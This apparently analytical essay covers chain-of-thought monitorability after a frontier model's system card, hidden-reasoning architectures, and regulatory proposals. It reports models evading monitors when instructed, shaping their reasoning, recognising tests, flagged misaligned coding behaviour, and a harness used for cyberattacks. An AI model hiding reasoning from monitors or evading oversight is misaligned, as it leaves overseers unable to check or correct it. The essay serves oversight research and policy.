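OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI gave Astra tasks and had its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, act as a monitor and answer questions about what Astra had done. In one type of test, researchers added a hint to a question, checked whether the hint had affected Astra's answer, and asked the monitor whether it had.

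The score is essentially the share of answers that a hint influenced that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. If it detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent, it scores 0.72. If it flags every answer, it scores 0 because it clears none.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it usually scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored lower on Astra when it could see everything, but higher when it saw only actions and final answers. Most of the drop came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. One of those two involved health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that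 seemed independent of that opinion.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its chain of thought turned off. Astra could do far more tasks this way than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer, so it could not write its working in the answer instead. Tests by AISI suggested that its time horizon without a chain of thought had risen about tenfold. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, ordinary time horizons would take more than 14 months to rise that much. *Think Fast*, by Gould and colleagues, reported that earlier models had also been improving at tasks without a chain of thought.

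A third set of tests measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and treats it as a warning sign, because a model that can shape its chain of thought may also be able to make it misleading. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write down.

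Astra's behaviour scores improved while its monitorability fell. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave this kind of improvement as a reason to release Astra despite the drop in monitorability.

But lower monitorability makes a good behaviour score harder to trust. Astra's chain of thought showed signs that it had recognized a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This check relies on the chain of thought, though, and Astra writes less there than its predecessor.

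### Training, skill or depth?

OpenAI's controllability tests give some support to Pachocki's claim that the causes don't depend on architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in controllability, which occurred especially during reinforcement learning. A network's layout normally stays fixed during this stage, so an increase then suggests that training was the cause. But OpenAI's statement covers only controllability. OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought, though the two increases may not have exactly the same causes.

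Other companies have reported similar trends. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its chain of thought was still readable and informative. If all these models are ordinary transformers, looping can't be the common cause. But the companies keep their architectures largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are.

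Raschka's simpler explanation is that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for using fewer. He thinks Astra's shorter chains could have the same cause.

This plausibly explains much of the shortening, but a monitor has less to read whether a model writes less because it is more skilled or because it has extra layers. In OpenAI's tests, longer chains were generally easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna at equal performance, even if nobody complained about it. Greater skill also doesn't obviously explain why Astra remained harder to monitor in two environments when the chains were of similar length.

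Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The same evidence is also consistent with better training. The puzzle experiments by He and colleagues give some reason to think that a modest increase in depth could matter, since small transformers with more layers could follow many more moves without writing. However, the researchers had trained those models on the puzzle, and the much larger Qwen3-32B did badly without a chain of thought, so a deep network may not use its depth this way unless it is trained to.

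Depth and training could therefore both have contributed. Extra depth would give a model room for more internal reasoning, and reinforcement learning could teach it to use that room. OpenAI could estimate each contribution by training two models with the same data and methods, one deeper than the other, and testing both without a chain of thought at several stages of training. If the deeper model was far ahead before reinforcement learning, depth would be a likely cause. If both models improved by a similar amount during reinforcement learning, training would be the better explanation. Even a fairly small version of this experiment would be more informative than further debate over the term "looped".

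### Passing more than a word to the next step

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a model a much wider internal route from one token to the next. An ordinary transformer discards most of what its last layer computes. The models in the experiment have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so choosing one token passes on at most 16.6 bits of information. The final vector contains 1,536 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, about 1,500 times as much.

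Their design still chooses a token, but it also sends the final vector back to the first layer:

next input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

Here *h* is the final vector from the previous step and *e* is the vector for the token the model has just written. W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The token determines how much of each number in W₁h is kept. For example, if W₁h is (2, −1) and the token's part is (0.5, 0.9), the next input is (1, −0.9). The operation adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token.

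The change barely affects the total number of steps in a long answer, but it greatly increases how many of them can avoid readable text. Information can bypass the written tokens through the vectors, so over 1,000 tokens a 24-layer model's hidden path can be up to 24,000 layers long instead of 24. The model still writes text throughout, so someone who reads only its output might not notice the change.

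Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. In most runs, they trained an ordinary transformer for the first 75 per cent of the run and then added the new connection. After further training to follow instructions, the best version solved 73.1 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4 per cent, and one trained on 1 trillion tokens solved 70.1 per cent. The new model used about 1.5 times as much training computation as the ordinary model with the same data, which may explain part of the gain.

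Before instruction training, the models often wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems when they used the new connection, as we would expect if they were keeping intermediate results in the vectors instead of writing them down. The effect was weaker after instruction training, or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because ordinary models had written the example solutions, and the new models learned from them to write everything out again. They suggest that training a model on its own solutions might keep its solutions short, but they have not tested this.

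The experiment therefore supports both sides of the Astra dispute. The architecture seems to have allowed shorter reasoning, but training strongly influenced whether the model reasoned more briefly. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about Astra, because the hidden path in a full-bandwidth transformer grows with every token, while ordinary looping adds a fixed amount of depth to each one. Raschka notes that the researchers didn't test whether the shorter solutions were less faithful to what the model computed, or whether simply adding more layers would also shorten them.

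Wang and colleagues accept that their design makes monitoring harder, but suggest that researchers could build monitors to read the vectors directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It finds that reasoning in internal vectors is not always harder to monitor than written reasoning. In one approach, the researchers translated the internal steps into words and trained monitors on the translations. On mathematics problems, these monitors did as well as a more direct method of reading the model's internal state, but they fell short of it on question answering. They also held up fairly well on unfamiliar mathematics but did worse on unfamiliar questions.

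### When drafts may or may not be readable

The same architecture can seem alarming or ordinary, depending on whether people can read the information it passes between steps. One example is DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. It fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and an extra vector for each position.

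*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher ratio would normally be about 7 to 10.

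The architecture suggested a way to test which figure was more realistic. DiffusionGemma makes each extra vector by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. For example, if it gives "cat" a probability of 70 per cent and "dog" 30 per cent, the result is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog". If only the likely tokens matter, a person can read the vector as a short list of candidate words.

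Engels and colleagues tested this by removing information about unlikely tokens. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. This shows that the model doesn't need much hidden information in those vectors for these tasks.

They also checked whether the remaining tokens made sense by comparing them with the model's final text on 800 prompts from real users. Among tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled the final token at that position or nearby, even in the earliest revisions, so most seemed to be guesses at the final wording. The eight most likely tokens were harder to interpret, especially in later revisions, because once the model was almost certain of one token, the other seven were often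 close to random.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 also scored similarly on monitorability tests from the same suite that OpenAI used, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. One reason may be that its answers took up several blocks. It finishes each block of ordinary text before starting the next, so reasoning that continues across blocks has to go through readable tokens. The tests are therefore less informative about reasoning within a single block.

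Engels and colleagues found one case in which the final text left out a necessary step. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, but to replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it. A person who saw only the finished answer would miss the 3, although it was easy to see in the drafts. Monitors for such models may therefore need access to intermediate drafts as well as the final text.

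The favourable result may not apply to other designs. Engels and colleagues warn that DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to real tokens because of how the model builds them, and that extensive reinforcement learning might make a future model's vectors much less readable. A typical looped transformer doesn't turn its vectors back into a mixture of tokens between passes, so limiting them to a few likely words might hurt its performance much more, but testing this would require access to the weights.

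## Should rules refer to a model's design or to its results?

Engels and colleagues needed a trained model to find out that DiffusionGemma's drafts were mostly readable. Lawmakers and companies drafting industry commitments often need a rule that applies before a model exists. They can base it on the model's design, the amount of computation used to train it, or test results. Current laws mostly use computation to identify the models that need attention, and rely on tests to assess how dangerous those models are. Architecture plays a small part in these laws, though some researchers want to give it a larger one.

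### What current rules use

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. Under Article 51 (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026), a model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so compute substitutes for a test result. A developer can challenge the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

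Compute has the advantage that developers know the figure early. They allocate computing resources before training starts, according to Recital 112 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

Annex XI of the Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the number of parameters, but this information doesn't automatically trigger any further duty. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when the presumption doesn't apply. The list of criteria in the EU AI Act website's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. It then adds benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users.

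Architecture matters more in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that signs it must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison covers benchmark scores and other characteristics such as architecture. A company that replaced a dense model with a looped one might therefore have to pay for a new outside evaluation even if the scores were the same. That seems reasonable, because standard benchmarks missed a weakness when MiniMax tried linear attention.

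California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each company sets its own capability thresholds in that plan. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used the same compute figure but also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate a covered model.

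The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines risk levels by what a model could help someone do. For example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The definition doesn't mention layers, parameters or operations.

| Rule | Main trigger | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ training operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Compute, then results |
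| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, data, compute, benchmarks, users and other criteria | Mixed |
| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe" models | Comparable benchmark scores and similar characteristics | Results and design |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute and company size |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ability to help cause a specified harm | Results |

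### Two models at the compute threshold

Suppose one company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters, and another trains a mixture of experts with the same total but only 40 billion active parameters. Both use 10 trillion tokens of text. With the usual estimate of 6 operations per active parameter per token, the totals are:

dense model: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵

mixture of experts: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁴

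EU law presumes that the dense model has high-impact capabilities but makes no such presumption about the mixture of experts, which could train on almost 42 trillion tokens before reaching the EU threshold. Neither model comes near California's threshold.

The matched experiments give some support for treating the two models differently, since the dense one would probably be better at mathematics. But the two would recall about the same number of facts, so treating them differently is harder to defend if the danger comes from specialized knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens.

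A dense model with 40 billion parameters is a better comparison for judging the threshold, because it would use the same 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations as the mixture of experts. The mixture of experts would probably be the better model, yet both would count the same under the threshold. If routing made each operation three times as effective, a mixture of experts trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations would fall well below the threshold but match a dense model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

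Counting parameters instead would create other problems. Annex XIII refers only to "the number of parameters of the model", without specifying total or active ones. The two 400-billion-parameter models have the same total, but one has ten times as many active parameters as the other. A parameter count also doesn't account for looping. A dense model with 100 billion parameters that runs all its blocks twice would use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, twice as many as an estimate based on its stored parameters would give. A count of the operations performed would include the second pass.

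EU lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date. Article 51 tasks the Commission with amending it as algorithms and hardware improve, and Recital 111 calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's capabilities and risk. One way to adjust for design is to use effective compute. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this, calling for a full assessment when a model's effective compute in risky areas had grown fourfold. This approach requires estimating how much compute each new design saves, and estimates from small experiments can be badly wrong if the saving grows with scale.

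### Letting any design pass

None of the rules in the table limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. People who want such a limit often call this hidden reasoning "neuralese", meaning that the model passes information to itself as vectors instead of words. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, opened the 2026 online thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* with a proposal that doesn't mention architecture.

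Hubinger proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after good elicitation. The monitor could use any method of reading the model's internals that the company uses in practice. A looped model could therefore pass if the company had learned to read its vectors, while an ordinary transformer that had become good at planning sabotage without writing anything down could fail.

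Hubinger argues that hidden reasoning is harmful almost entirely because it helps models evade oversight, so companies should measure that effect directly. Some developers may believe they can interpret vectors well enough to make a new architecture safe, and if they are right, they should be able to demonstrate it. A company whose model fails the test could improve its monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement or a transparency measure instead of a full ban.

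The hardest part, as Hubinger acknowledges, is deciding how much elicitation to use. If testers train a model directly and heavily against the monitor, it may learn to evade the monitor in a way it never would in ordinary use. With too little elicitation, the test understates what the model can do. Hubinger proposes matching the pressure the model would realistically face in training. For instance, if the company sometimes penalizes certain words in the chain of thought, testers should apply a similar penalty.

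A results-based rule also has to cover whether the company uses the monitor it tested. OpenAI's monitor, for example, wasn't running during the attack on Hugging Face. One commenter in the thread similarly questioned Hubinger's premise because both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently failed to prevent serious incidents.

### Deciding before the money is spent

A reply in the thread calls Hubinger's proposal reasonable and better than no commitment, but argues that companies also need to agree not to train models that reason in neuralese. The main reason is that an agreement about architecture settles the matter before a company has paid for training. By the time it can test a finished model, its staff have worked on the model for months and have strong incentives to release it. They can argue that the testers used too much elicitation or that the test was unlike real use, and the same dispute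 would recur with every new model. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating a very expensive training run, so the company would be tempted to try a little fine-tuning and declare the problem solved.

Another part of the reply is that sabotage tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for. A person reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody had thought to test. They would lose that chance if the reasoning moved into vectors, even if the new model passed every existing test.

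Another comment defends the results-based approach on practical grounds, since clear evidence of harm is more likely than a theoretical worry to persuade a company to drop a new technique. This is a good point, but the evidence may arrive late. A new architecture might at first make no difference to what a model can do without a chain of thought, and only speed up improvement from one generation to the next. Suppose two designs both start with a time horizon of 10 minutes without a chain of thought. If the old design's horizon doubles with each generation and the new one's triples, they reach 20 and 30 minutes in the next generation, a difference that a noisy test might miss. Two generations later they reach 80 and 270 minutes, but by then the company may have built its whole training process around the new design.

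Small experiments could reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues saw signs of shorter written reasoning in a full-bandwidth transformer with only 1 billion parameters, so a company could look for such effects before it commits to a large model. But the company couldn't be confident that a small effect would stay small in a larger model, so the argument for settling some questions in advance is strongest for designs that allow very long hidden reasoning and weaker for those that add a few layers.

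Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests another way to act early. An outside body would control AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of particular disasters up to 12 months ahead, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. They could take architecture into account without lawmakers having to name a forbidden design. But regulators would have few past disasters to check the forecasts against, so they might struggle to tell whether an estimate of 1 per cent should have been 0.1 or 10 per cent.

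### A category or a number

A rule about design has to specify which designs it covers. The online post *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares two definitions of neuralese. Under the categorical definition, a model uses neuralese if it feeds its own output back to itself in a form other than natural language. Under the threshold definition, a model uses neuralese if it can perform more than a certain number of successive steps before it produces readable text.

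The depth threshold is closer to what matters for monitoring. Running 128 layers eight times gives the same depth as a model with 1,024 separate layers, and neither is obviously harder to monitor. But there is no agreed number for the threshold, and companies don't publish how many layers their leading models have. The post compares this to a speed limit sign with no number on it. When OpenAI said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, there was no limit to compare it with.

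The post favours the categorical rule because it gives companies an obvious place to stop. It compares the rule to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even the smallest, though they have less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, because a limit based on explosive power would have no natural stopping point. In sport, by contrast, officials ban doping as a category of behaviour and use numerical limits in drug tests to help enforce the ban, but few people would accept clean test results as proof that an athlete had never cheated.

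A rule against a category of designs can also cover models that pose little danger. A strict ban on recurrence would probably include Mamba, although its opaque serial depth is fairly low. DiffusionGemma is harder to classify because its status depends on whether people can read its drafts, which researchers had to determine by experiment. Both definitions therefore require some results, and the simplest workable rule may be to treat recurrence as a warning sign and let developers present evidence that their own versions are readable.

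### Advice, disclosure and trade secrets

In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals as from its chain of thought. The Forum considered both ordinary transformers and mixtures of experts suitable. It also recommended that developers publish monitorability scores and use them when choosing a design. For instance, a company might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

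The Forum has left companies a lot of discretion, because all else is seldom equal when a developer considers a new architecture. The developer usually expects it to be faster, cheaper or more capable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. All developers might prefer that everyone accept this tax, but each may fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may be enough. A larger one may require national laws or an international agreement, along with a way to check that companies comply.

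Giving up looping may still require only a modest increase in training compute. The highest saving in *SMELT* is 18 per cent, so a developer who gave up looping would need about 22 per cent more compute, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest a smaller increase. If the increase is also small for leading models, an agreement would be easier to reach now, before some company discovers a design that saves more compute.

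Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release, proposes disclosure instead of a ban. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes unreleased research prototypes, partly because it is easier to abandon a design at that stage. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. About every six months, outside experts would review the company's evidence and run their own experiments.

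Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that they would have to share some intellectual property, but its proposal limits how much. A company could report depth as a multiple of an open model's, for example "three times as deep as Gemma 3 27B", which doesn't reveal how many layers the model has or whether it loops. Outside evaluators would not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluators about any false statements. A competitor could still learn from a sudden jump in depth that the company had found a new technique, but Kahn's article shows that such news can leak anyway, and in a more confusing form.

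Companies might also game the measure by looking for clever ways to rewrite their own network as a shallower circuit, so that they can report a lower depth. Redwood Research therefore proposes that they apply the same tricks to the open models in the comparison. Hidden communication between agents is a harder problem. If one agent receives part of another's KV cache, the two can exchange a great deal of unreadable information while adding little depth, so Redwood Research also asks companies whether their agents share vectors or unreadable memories. As another check on depth, it suggests measuring whether a new design improves performance with no chain of thought faster than it improves overall performance.

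Davies and Bearman would have companies disclose results instead. They propose four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the chain of thought helps them do so. Each has been reported by at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the three companies has reported all four. These figures would be more useful than depth to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model. They are less useful for explaining why monitorability is changing, so researchers trying to predict how monitorable the next model will be would want both kinds of disclosure.

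A rule based on design can also become outdated. A ban on "looped transformers" would not cover the full-bandwidth transformer, which allows much longer hidden reasoning. It would also still restrict looped models even if researchers learned to read their vectors reliably. The Forum's advice allows for such progress, because the preference lasts only until interpretability methods catch up. Lawmakers could similarly set an expiry date or, as in Article 51, a duty to revise the threshold.

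### Gains from outside the model

People can make a model more capable after its release, whatever rule-makers choose to measure. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, divide these improvements into three main kinds. Users can give a model more computation while it answers, put it in a better harness, or combine it with restricted assets such as classified data. None of these adds to the operations used in training or requires a change to the architecture.

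Goemans and colleagues give the example of a method that combines many attempts at an answer, which let a model with 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate harness around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for cyberattacks in 2025. A training compute threshold or a ban on certain architectures would treat a model the same way before and after such changes. A capability test would detect the change only if the testers had used a similar harness or repeated the test later.

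Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models after release and to watch public benchmarks for new ways of improving the models. They also suggest a more manageable aim for elicitation, in which testers ask what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do, rather than the most it could ever do. A student with $1,000 and a weekend may get very different results from a government with a year.

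Other rules could apply outside the model. A company that builds a coding agent far more capable than the model inside it could have its own duty to test the agent. Governments could also regulate developers as organizations, as California partly does by setting a revenue threshold. Cloud providers might watch for suspicious bursts of computation, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that the burst from one dangerous task would stand out among ordinary customers' work. They also acknowledge serious privacy problems.

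The strongest objection is that the underlying model still limits what any harness can achieve. Most of the impressive examples use models at or near the frontier, so regulating those models is still an efficient way to reduce risk. Goemans and colleagues agree that such rules should stay, but point out that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level with the right additions. The EU's Code already addresses part of this problem. Developers who sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that risk assessment should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The chapter also mentions "system architecture", which refers to the design of the whole product and may change several times while the network inside stays the same.
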